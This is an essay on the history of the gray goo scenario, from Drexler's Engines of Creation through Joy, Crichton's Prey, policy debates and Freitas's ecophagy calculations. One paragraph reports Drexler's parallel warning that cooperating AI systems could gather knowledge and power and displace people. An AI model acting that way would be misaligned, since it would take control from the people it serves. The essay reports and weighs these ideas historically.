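# The gray goo scenario: from Engines of Creation (1986) to the present

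## What Engines of Creation said about runaway replicators (1986)

Gray goo is a hypothetical disaster in which tiny self-copying machines escape and turn the living world into more machines. The name comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about what people could make if they could position individual molecules precisely. Drexler, an American engineer, called this ability nanotechnology, after the nanometer (a millionth of a millimeter), the unit chemists use to measure molecules. Most of the book's 300 or so pages concern medicine, spaceflight, computing and cheap manufacturing, while two paragraphs and an endnote discuss gray goo.

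The worry predates Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list writers in every decade from the 1910s on who feared that self-copying machines would get out of hand. They credit Drexler with the first discussion of how to develop molecular ones safely, and that discussion takes up far more of his book than the disaster does.

### Assemblers and the bottle of chemicals

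Engines of Creation centers on the assembler, a molecular machine that would build structures by placing reactive molecules where its program directs. Drexler's evidence that such a machine could exist came from biology. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins by linking amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but an assembler would make nearly anything that chemistry allows, somewhat as a computer-driven machine shop can cut nearly any part.

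In Drexler's sketch of the machine, a box supports a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader steps through a molecular tape whose bumps encode instructions, like the holes in punched paper tape. Conveyors bring in fuel and groups of atoms, and the arm moves each group into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it. A human arm can flap several times a second, and Drexler reckoned that an assembler's arm, being about fifty million times shorter, could move about fifty million times faster. He assumed only a million operations a second, a rate that the fastest enzymes nearly reach. Freitas and Merkle count this as the first generic design for a molecular assembler.

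Even at a million atoms per second, a single assembler would be too slow to be useful as a factory. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms, which one assembler would need some 1.6 billion years to place. Making a kilogram in an hour would take around 14 quadrillion assemblers, too many to build one at a time, so assemblers would have to build more assemblers.

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. Drexler's replicator in *Engines of Creation*, whose description Freitas and Merkle reprint, has several assembler arms, a tape reader, some chemical processing equipment and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the parts would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave room for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or a little under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium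 takes under good conditions.

In chapter 4, Drexler asked readers to imagine one such replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Each copy also builds copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours (36,000 seconds), it has doubled 36 times and reached about 68 billion (2³⁶), whereas the original building alone would have made only 36 copies.

If each replicator has a billion atoms, most of them carbon, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the whole ten-hour population weighs between one and two milligrams. About eight hours later, the population weighs a ton. After about 138 doublings, or 38 hours, it outweighs the Earth. These figures agree with Drexler's rounder ones of less than a day to reach a ton and less than two to outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that the growth would go that far only "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before."

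The arithmetic is correct, and it implies that someone watching the bottle would see almost nothing for ten hours and then have very little time to act. It doesn't show how fast replicators would spread outdoors, because the bottle holds ready-made feedstock, whereas a machine in a forest would have to extract its atoms from wood, rock and water and find the energy to do so. Bacteria double about as fast as Drexler's machine and could, on paper, also outweigh the planet within a couple of days. They haven't done so in more than three billion years, partly because they run out of food. Robert Freitas later worked out the corresponding physical limits for machines.

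### The gray goo passage

In Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction," Drexler argued that assemblers would be able to build everything that ribosomes can, and more, so replicators made with assemblers would be able to do everything that living things do, and more. He compared this to early transistor computers, which soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because the transistor was a better component. He thought even early replicators could likewise beat the most advanced organisms.

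Drexler gave two examples, of which only the second became the popular image of gray goo. In the first, artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that no animal can eat. They take the light without needing to attack anything, and everything that depends on real plants starves. In the second, tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" spread on the wind like pollen, consume what they land on, and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days."

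The argument is weakest where it moves from better components to victory in the wild. Solar cells already captured energy better than leaves (a crop plant stores around one percent of the sunlight that falls on it, and cells of the 1980s turned ten percent or more into electricity). But a leaf is part of a system that also builds more leaves out of air, water and dirt, in all weathers, while other organisms try to eat it. Transistors never had to do any of this. Assemblers could in principle build a machine with all these abilities, but the early machines would not necessarily have them. Drexler offered no calculation in the chapter to support "a matter of days." The figure seems to be the replication time from his bottle example, applied to an environment that lacks the bottle's chemicals.

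Drexler's conclusion was also conditional: he wrote that dangerous replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we made no preparation." The rest of the chapter discusses how to prepare.

Drexler presented the name "gray goo" as already in use among people who followed nanotechnology, and he pointed out that the replicators did not have to be gray or gooey. The drab name emphasized that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. Winning an evolutionary contest would make them "superior" only in the sense that they spread, which is no reason for people to value them. He closed the passage by warning that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

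Immediately afterwards, Drexler made the same argument about artificial intelligence. Genetic evolution had limited the speed of brains, he argued, but human engineering would make machines faster, and AI systems working together could come to out-think whole societies. Depending on their goals, they might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. Here too, he wrote, winning would not make the winners better by any standard except competitive ability. The two warnings are deliberately parallel, even in their phrasing. Drexler also expected AI systems to do much of the engineering for both advanced replicators and the defenses against them.

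### Buying time

Drexler thought preparation would be difficult because people would be able to build dangerous replicators before they could build defenses against them. An attacker has to design only one machine that works, while a defender has to design a system that can stop all such machines, including ones nobody has thought of yet. He compared the gap to the one between a bacterium and an immune system, which is far more complicated. Most of his safeguards are ways of getting through the period when only the threat could be built.

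The simplest safeguard is for developers to keep early replicators behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. Drexler thought this would be easy, since the first replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would have designed them to escape.

Developers can also build replicators that would fail if they escaped the laboratory. A counter, like the mechanism that limits how often some cells divide, can stop a replicator after a fixed number of copies. Developers can also make a replicator depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory, so that it stops working outside. Living cells have survival abilities because their ancestors needed them, but engineers starting from scratch can leave those abilities out.

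One objection is that a replicator might mutate, lose its counter, and adapt. Drexler wanted designs that cannot evolve. Each machine would carry spare copies of its instructions, repair any that changed, and shut down long before it had accumulated enough damage for a mutation to last. Even a mutation that did last would probably be fatal. Random changes to ordinary computer programs usually make them crash rather than work slightly differently, which leaves no working variants for natural selection to act on. Organisms are good at evolving partly because they descend from organisms that were good at it.

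These measures deal with accidents, which Drexler considered the easier problem. He called keeping assemblers from being stolen and abused "a different and greater problem" because it pits the designers against intelligent opponents. A counter would not stop a thief who knew how to remove it. He drew this distinction in the first edition, in the same chapter as the gray goo passage, though it fits poorly with that passage's closing words about accidents.

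He came to think so himself. In an afterword of 1990, Drexler singled out the page with the accident warning as misleading. There is little incentive, he now stressed, to build a replicator that even resembles one able to survive in nature. He offered the example of a car, which needs gasoline, oil and brake fluid. No mere accident could enable a car to live in the woods and refuel itself from tree sap; somebody would have to work hard and cleverly to make one that did. A replicator designed for a vat of prepared fluid is in the same position. The problem was enormous, he wrote, and it was one of abuse. (He later went further and concluded that manufacturers need no self-copying assemblers at all.)

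*Engines of Creation* proposes two interim measures against abuse, both of which make theft less worthwhile. Limited assemblers would make only what their builders programmed them to make, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or never. If the public can get cheap houses, cars and computers from machines that cannot produce a dangerous replicator, few people have a reason to steal or reinvent unrestricted assemblers.

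Scientists and engineers would still want assemblers that they could program freely. Drexler imagined a sealed assembler laboratory for them, about the size of a thumb, that plugs into a computer. Its central workspace is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a tiny demolition charge and a strong diamond shell surround the workspace. If anyone tries to break in, the sensors set off the charge and the heat destroys everything inside, while the shell contains the blast. Only information can leave the lab, so a researcher could build even a voracious replicator and watch what it does.

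Drexler did not expect these precautions to work forever, because other groups would follow the first developers and one of them would eventually build assemblers without the limits. For the long run he proposed active shields, which would be standing populations of machines spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells destroy germs. Built-in constraints would keep the shields' owners from using them to attack. Before anyone relied on a shield outside, he wanted engineers and hobbyists to develop the shields through contests inside sealed laboratories, with one side inventing threats and the other inventing defenses.

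### Why not a ban?

In chapter 12, Drexler gave two reasons for thinking that a worldwide ban on assemblers would fail. First, ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or commercial benefits, and there is no obvious place to stop. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need rare isotopes, which set them apart from other technology. Second, inspectors would have almost nothing to look for, because replicators are microscopic, unlike reactors and missile systems.

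Drexler argued that if a ban cannot hold everywhere, the countries that obey it will lose the lead to those that do not, and that with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. He did see a use for selective delay, to hold back threats until defenses were ready. Writing during the Cold War, he mainly recommended that the democracies keep their technological lead, use it to build shields, and act as unthreateningly as they could.

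This depends heavily on whoever is ahead behaving well. Drexler rejected conquest as a way of suppressing the technology, partly because he thought nobody could trust the conqueror, and the same doubt applies to a leading power that is filling the world with its own invisible machines. Rivals might well strike before the shield was finished, which is how Drexler expected them to react to a secret military program. In a paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud argued that unilateral "peace through strength" would lead toward another world war. He preferred international arms control with verification and collective security, but granted that it would take unprecedented cooperation.

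### Whether a defense could win

The long-term plan depends entirely on working shields, but in 1986 nobody could describe either the shields or the threats, so Drexler argued by analogy. Bacteria use enzymes to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and animals use white blood cells against bacteria. The defenders have survived a billion years of this arms race, so molecular machines can evidently defend against molecular replicators. He explained that defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiled resources and abundant allies, and that an immune system that has recognized a germ can mobilize the entire body against it. A shield could have the same advantages, plus designs produced by automated engineering systems running perhaps a million times faster than human engineers.

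The analogy shows that defense is possible in principle, but it is much less reassuring about the first encounter with a new threat. Drexler granted that immune defenses often fail. They tend to fail when a host meets something new. A fungus from Asia killed billions of American chestnuts in the early twentieth century, and another has driven dozens of frog species to extinction. Life as a whole survived these losses because other trees and frogs remained. A shield for the whole biosphere would have no such reserve, so it would have to succeed against the first serious attack.

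Immune systems also succeed partly because germs depend on their hosts, so a germ that kills every host dies out too. Someone who designs a replicator as a weapon need not care what happens to it afterwards. Immune systems also sometimes attack the body they protect, and Bill Joy raised this objection to active shields in 2000.

Drexler would answer most of this by pointing to the leading power's head start. If that power has automated engineers for a year before anyone else catches up, its shield will have something like a million years of design work behind it and will face only what an attacker can build in secret. That may be right, but the argument then depends on the lead and the AI systems, and no longer on the analogy with white blood cells.

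## How Bill Joy and Michael Crichton brought gray goo to the public (2000 to 2004)

Gray goo first reached a mass readership in November 1986, when the magazine *Omni* ran an article on Drexler's ideas. It became a subject of wide public argument only in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had earlier developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He had given a short version of the essay, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. His warnings drew attention because he was one of the industry's leading technologists, although they were not entirely new, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil remarked in his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000).

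### Joy's argument

Joy gave gray goo only a few paragraphs, as Drexler had. He wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together, and worried that the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single self-copying robot or microbe can become many. In 25 years of work on computer networks, Joy had seen programs multiply out of control, which at worst disables a machine or a network. He feared much worse damage from the same failure in the physical world.

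Joy also worried about who would have these technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programs. Joy expected the new technologies to require none of these. Companies would develop them for profit, and knowledge alone would be enough to use them, so a small group or a single person could do damage that once only states could do. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." He was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

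Self-replication removes the need for a large weapons factory, but only once somebody has the first replicator. If building it takes a national laboratory, knowledge alone is not enough. Joy imagined a world where assemblers were already in wide commercial use. Drexler had imagined the same world, which is why he proposed limited assemblers.

Joy had known of these dangers for years without worrying much about them. He read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and enjoyed it, and he used to ask people to design a vampire with nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. Then physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In 1998 Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that predicted intelligent robots. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules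 serve as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010, but he now expected another 30 years of progress. By 2030, he thought, machines would be a million times as powerful as existing personal computers, which might be enough to run an intelligent robot.

He also concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years." This doesn't follow from Hasslacher's news about molecules that switch a current. An assembler needs an arm that puts other molecules where a program directs, and Joy cited no experiment that came close to producing one. He mostly argued that molecular electronics would become enormously profitable within the decade, and that the profits would draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. That was a fair guess about investors, but more money can't make an assembler chemically feasible.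 Frank Schirrmacher, a German newspaper publisher, wrote on the website Edge that Joy and his critic Robert Freitas were debating a technology so remote that even the word "infancy" would be premature. No assembler existed by 2020, when Joy's 20 years ended.

### The laboratory accident

Joy reproduced nearly all of Drexler's gray goo passage, including the line about accidents with replicating assemblers. He then wrote that gray goo would be a depressing end to the human adventure, one "that could stem from a simple laboratory accident," and added "Oops."

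Drexler's chapter contains nothing like that sentence. It treats accidents as the easier problem, and by 1990 Drexler had disowned the emphasis on them. Joy also wrote about deliberate use, though the accident is easier to remember. He thought that terrorists could build devices that attacked only one region or one genetically distinct group, so the terrorists wouldn't have to be suicidal to release them.

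Joy's sentence about a laboratory accident also became attached to Drexler's name. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, introduced the passage with the words "As Drexler first warned" and included Joy's sentence without crediting him. Freitas seems to have copied from *Wired* rather than from the book, because Drexler wrote "if we made no preparation" and both Joy and Freitas have "make." Anyone who learned of gray goo from this paper, the first technical one on it, could easily have thought that Drexler had predicted a laboratory accident. Freitas himself wrote in the next paragraph that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident." When he and Ralph Merkle reprinted the passage four years later in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they left out Joy's sentence but kept "make."

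Joy called some of Drexler's safeguards naive, but he argued against only one, the active shield. He wrote that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He overstated his case, since he did not explain how this failure would happen, but a shield would face a real difficulty. It would have to destroy dangerous replicators while sparing bacteria, which are also tiny, numerous and self-replicating. Joy did not discuss sealed laboratories, copy counters or replicators that need a synthetic vitamin, all of which Drexler had proposed to guard against the kind of accident Joy described.

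### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy first briefly considered moving into space, but objected that this would leave most people behind and might well take the same problems along. He then considered shields and ruled them out too. The only realistic choice he saw was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge that leads to them.

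Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, in part because they would take great effort to create but little to copy, and an international convention banned them in 1972. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections similar to those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering companies and computer networks. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and have a duty to blow the whistle. He admitted that this would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and that the technologies' military and commercial uses are hard to separate.

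The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who debated him at Davos in January 2001, pointed out in his account of the debate for The New York Review of Books that the Soviet Union had violated the 1972 convention on a large scale until 1991. Dyson still thought the world much safer with the convention than without it. That seems right for germ weapons, but a treaty with one large violator gives little protection against a machine that only has to escape once. Armies were also the only customers for biological weapons, so giving them up deprived nobody of a cure or a product.

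Merkle, a computer scientist who advised the Foresight Institute, pressed the point about violators in a June 2000 interview, quoted in the institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would simply ensure that the remaining 0.01 percent would develop the technology. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Freitas added that a ban would hold back defenses first, because the responsible groups that would have built them would obey it. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds's example that Britain outlawed private experiments with rockets and explosives in 1875, and German missiles later fell on London. The example is a poor one because the German army paid for those missiles, and a ban on private experiments didn't stop the British government from building its own.

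Merkle's argument is also hard to reconcile with another point made by Joy's critics. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, recalled that the first people to think seriously about gray goo found it harder to design than they had imagined, and that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one. If gray goo does require a large and skilled program, the 0.01 percent will probably fail, and even an imperfect ban would delay it. If a small group can build it, Merkle is right about bans, but Joy's concern about small groups is also justified.

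Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger and said he often found himself defending Joy against skeptics, but he rejected giving up a whole field. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of miniaturization everywhere, so nobody could cancel it like a single project, and suppressing it would drive the work underground. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a Foresight Institute guideline against building anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture," in which replicators have to receive their instructions from a central source instead of carrying them, so a runaway machine would have no instructions for copying itself.

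So Kurzweil would have banned gray goo itself, and he described the disagreement as one about "granularity," or how narrow a ban should be. Biologists had already tried a similarly narrow ban. Dyson recalled that in the 1970s they stopped all gene-splicing experiments worldwide for ten months, wrote safety rules, forbade the most dangerous experiments and resumed work, and that no serious harm to health followed in 25 years. Researchers can evidently keep to a narrow ban, at least while a field is young and there's little money in it.

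Dyson's deeper objection was to censoring inquiry in advance. He borrowed from John Milton, who argued in 1644 that the authorities should punish a book only after it had done harm. Joy's case was that some technologies might leave no chance to act after the harm was done. By late 2003, however, Joy had moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. Freitas and Merkle quote him as wanting to "give the good guys a head start," which is close to what Drexler had recommended in 1986.

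### Crichton's *Prey*

Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published the novel *Prey* in November 2002. It spent four weeks at the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. In the story, a struggling company called Xymos is developing a cloud of flying micro-robots as a spy camera for the US Army. After the Army withdraws its funding, one of the developers releases a swarm in the Nevada desert, and the swarm begins to hunt.

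In *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you* (2003), Chris Phoenix explained how the novel's swarm is supposed to work. Phoenix cofounded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the risks of molecular manufacturing. In the novel, bacteria make chemicals that go into assemblers. Other bacteria, with the assemblers attached to them, supply the material for the robots, each of which has a computer and a solar cell. The robots do not copy themselves directly. The less capable ones die off and the better ones become the model for the next batch, which is how the swarm learns. Some robots also settle inside people and take control of their minds.

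| | Gray goo passage (1986) | *Prey* (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies in the wild | Yes | Yes, by way of assemblers and bacteria |
| Attacks living things | The "bacteria" consume them; the "plants" crowd them out | Hunts wildlife and people |
| Travels | On the wind, like pollen | Flies about as fast as a man can run |
| Evolves | Not mentioned; elsewhere Drexler wants designs that cannot | Yes, within days |
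| Learns | No | Yes |
| Controls human minds | No | Yes |
| Destroys the biosphere | Yes, in "a matter of days" | No; the hero burns it and blows it up |

In 2004 the University of Toronto Magazine called gray goo the basis of Crichton's novel, but the two have little in common beyond self-replication. Drexler's replicators are unintelligent and dangerous because of their numbers, while Crichton's are dangerous because they become more intelligent. Crichton said he had wanted to see where distributed programming, biotechnology and nanotechnology were going. The novel's first epigraph, reprinted in Thinking Christian's *Book Review* (2005), is a prediction by Doyne Farmer and Aletta Belin about artificial organisms that evolve. The novel is closer to Joy's essay, which had already combined robots, microbes and nanotechnology in a single warning. Reason's *Be Afraid* (2002) described the novel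 as Joy's essay turned into fiction.

Crichton wanted readers to take the danger seriously, and he opened the book with an essay on artificial evolution. Reviewers who knew the science criticized the technology in detail. Dyson first argued that the robots were too small to fly fast. They are small enough to swim through the capillaries of the lung, and at that size air is as thick as molasses is to a human swimmer. He put their top speed at a tenth of an inch per second, about as fast as a snail. That limit depends on how much power such a machine can carry. Freitas had assumed far more power than living cells have, and concluded that tiny flyers could reach about ten meters per second.

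Phoenix's objections are more fundamental because they concern the evolution on which the plot depends. For the swarm to improve, a successful robot's program has to get back into the assemblers that build the next generation, and this would have required the company to invent a whole new set of molecular machinery. The robots' electronics need gallium and arsenic, which are scarce in a desert and even more so in the human body. And since the robots can't reproduce inside people, they can't learn to live there by trial and error, yet they do it immediately. Phoenix thought real gray goo would probably be harder to design than the Space Shuttle, and he found it absurd that a failing company could produce it in weeks by modifying a camera.

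Dyson was more forgiving. He compared *Prey* to Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, a 1957 novel that got nearly all its physics wrong but still taught people to fear a real danger, nuclear war. He found the developer believable as a capable person who takes wilder and wilder risks because she can't face the failure of her company. Drexler's laboratory walls and counters would do little to stop her, because she is an insider who releases the swarm on purpose.

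### Governments and campaigners

By 2003 politicians were dealing with two subjects that were both called "nanotechnology". Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blamed scientists and engineers for much of the confusion, because they used the word both for ordinary research on very small structures and for Drexler's far more ambitious molecular machines. Ordinary nanotechnology was already used in sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. The gray goo scenario involved only Drexler's machines, but people debating it in public often confused the two.

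In January 2003, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its immediate concern was that nobody knew how toxic manufactured nanoparticles might be. Among runaway replicators, it worried more about "green goo," meaning engineered organisms, than about gray goo.

That April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles wanted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology, and many of them wrote about gray goo. Writing in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, the prince complained about the headlines and said he had never used the term "gray goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet.

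In the United States, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) in the same month as the British headlines. Joy's essay was still under discussion three years after it appeared. In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told the members that nanotechnology was not a single field that they could simply relinquish. In December, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which mostly organized research funding and did not restrict any research. The act also ordered a study of whether responsible development called for standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into natural environments.

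On July 29, 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the report that the British government had requested. They judged self-replicating machines too far in the future to concern regulators. They were more worried about the particles that factories were already making, and recommended keeping manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more about them. This recommendation was closer to the ETC Group's position than readers of the gray goo headlines would expect.

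Much of the public was probably not frightened. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published a telephone survey of 1,536 Americans, who were on the whole more hopeful than worried about nanotechnology. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Most people had barely heard of the subject. In *Let Us Prey*, the historian McCray (2013) cites a 2006 survey in which 42 percent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology and another 27 percent only a little. McCray was surprised that year to find that his own father knew the word, but then realized that his father had probably taken *Prey* off McCray's bookshelf during a visit in 2004.

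## Freitas's calculation of how fast it could happen (2000)

Joy gave no estimate of how long gray goo would take to destroy the living world, and Drexler had offered only "a matter of days." Within weeks of Joy's essay, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote the first systematic calculation. He preferred the name "global ecophagy," the eating of the world's ecosystems. He calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by no more than 4°C. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

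Freitas first considered what the replicators could consume. Machines like those Drexler proposed would be made largely of carbon, which makes up about 23 percent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Ordinary rock also holds almost no usable energy. Living things supply both carbon and fuel, so the replicators would mainly threaten the thin layer of life on the surface, not the planet beneath it.

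### Growth, travel and raw materials

Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have two molecular arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms in all, and would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Drexler had allowed for a billion atoms in 1986. Each arm would place about a million atoms a second, so Freitas put the replication time at 100 seconds.

If nothing slows the replicators, their total mass after time t is

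M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the replication time. Freitas took 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms as the most that all the replicators could weigh, because living things contain about that much carbon. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine. The natural logarithm of this number is about 76, so the takeover would last 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

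The formula assumes that every new part starts working before the copy it belongs to is complete. Freitas thought it more practical to finish each copy before it starts working. The population then doubles every 100 seconds and needs about 109 doublings, which takes three hours. He also considered arms that move a hundred times faster, which would cut the two hours to 76 seconds. But they would run hot and make more errors, and he thought that speed was probably unachievable.

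These figures do not include travel time. Replicators released at a single point have to travel some 20,000 kilometers to reach the other side of the world. At 10 meters a second, about the average wind speed, the trip takes most of a month. Crowding slows them further, because machines in the middle of an infested area run out of material and only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle later explained in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the population on a surface then grows roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially.

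Many release points would largely remove this limit. With 100 evenly spaced sites, the replicators would need only three days to reach everything, and with 10,000 they would need six hours. A laboratory accident like the one Joy imagined would have one release point, so distance would delay the spread somewhat, but it would delay a planned release from many sites much less.

Raw materials are a weaker obstacle. The machine parts that Drexler had designed are 4 to 8 percent sulfur, whereas the human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for all life, is 0.2 percent sulfur. A replicator short of sulfur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, but that would only raise the copying time from 7,600 seconds to about 3.6 days, and Freitas thought careful design could probably reduce such shortages. He saw the greatest near-term risk in simpler machines that consume one uniform material,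 such as tire rubber or asphalt. The world's road asphalt weighs less than one percent as much as its living things, so machines that consume only asphalt would destroy roads but leave most of the biosphere intact.

### The heat limit

Freitas found that waste heat sets a stricter limit. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them gives off heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. The maximum rate at which the replicators can work therefore depends on how hot the planet is allowed to get.

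He applied this to the last doubling, when the replicators go from having converted half of the living world to having converted all of it:

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at temperature T − sunlight it absorbs)

In Freitas's model the Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, where T is its temperature in kelvins. Without replicators the two balance at 281 K. The real average is about 288 K, but the model leaves out clouds and the greenhouse effect. Freitas then allowed 4°C of warming, which he thought climatologists would notice at once. At 285 K the Earth radiates 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, which leaves 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators' waste heat.

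For the heat released, he assumed 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram and multiplied by the total biomass, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, to get 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months, which Freitas rounded up to 20. Here are some of his other results, converted from seconds:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
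| 285 K (4°C warmer) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19°C warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Anyone designing a replicator therefore has to choose between speed and concealment, because machines that work quickly heat the planet noticeably. Machines that stay cool enough to escape notice need months or years. They also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require removing between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass every year.

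In Freitas's example at 300 K, the global limit takes effect only once the replicators weigh 50 million metric tons. By his growth formula, a single machine could produce that many descendants in under two hours, ignoring travel time. The remaining doublings take about seven months. Satellites might find an outbreak much earlier by looking for hot spots, since one ton of these replicators working at full speed would release a gigawatt of heat, about the output of a large power station.

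### Whether the 20 months hold up

Freitas overestimated the heat that replication would produce. His figure of 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished product, but he multiplied it by the whole biomass, even though he had already calculated that the finished replicators could weigh at most 23 percent as much as the living things they consumed. He also described the last doubling as consuming the remaining half of the biosphere, yet his figures seem to include the heat from converting the whole biosphere.

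If making each kilogram of replicators takes 100 megajoules, the entire takeover releases about 1.2 × 10²³ joules of heat. At 4°C of warming, the Earth could shed that in about four and a half months. Freitas's estimate for burning the whole biosphere supports the lower figure. He calculated that it would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the heat he assigned to the last doubling. The rest would have to come from sunlight, which his formula already includes.

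Freitas's estimate of biomass was probably too high as well. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a census of all living things based on hundreds of studies, estimated 550 billion metric tons of carbon, half of his figure, with an uncertainty of about 1.7-fold either way. The heat limit is proportional to biomass, so his 19 months become nine or ten, and the corrected four and a half months become a little over two. Halving the supply of carbon shortens unchecked growth by only about 70 seconds out of 7,600.

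The assumption of 100 megajoules matters even more. Freitas took it from Drexler's 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, where it is the figure for manufacturing methods that nobody has tried especially hard to make efficient. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules was possible in theory if nearly every chemical step were reversible. At that figure, the last doubling could take around 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient and didn't expect early machines to do much better than natural enzymes.

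Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on cryptography, challenged this choice that May in a mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that Freitas had picked the wrong estimate, because anyone designing a replicator to escape notice would try to reduce its waste heat. Even plants, by Freitas's own reckoning, dissipate only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take up. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months in the 300 K example shrink to about three weeks.

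Robert Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper, answered the next day. He wrote that living chemistry had become efficient over billions of years of evolution, and that nanotechnology would not match it quickly. He added that machines save energy by working slowly, and that he knew of no evidence that they could be both efficient and fast.

Bradbury was probably right about the first machines, but his point about speed doesn't justify the 20-month estimate. Once heat limits replication, the last few doublings take weeks or months each instead of 100 seconds, so the replicators lose nothing by working slowly. They would still need nearly reversible chemistry, which nobody had designed.

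Finney also thought it absurd to suppose that replicators could consume the biosphere for 20 months and that only temperature measurements would reveal them, because people would notice the loss of New York first. Bradbury agreed, and explained that Freitas had been trying to define general limits.

If the designer doesn't care about detection, the replicators can work until water boils. At 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, and with the 2018 census figures, the heat limit then allows the whole takeover in between two days and a week, depending on how much of the heat spreads from the land to the oceans. So Drexler's "matter of days" is compatible with the heat limit, provided that the replicators are already nearly everywhere when they start and nobody stops them.

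### Replicators in the sea, on rock and in the air

Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply using nonliving material and then harm the biosphere. He thought early detection was feasible in every case.

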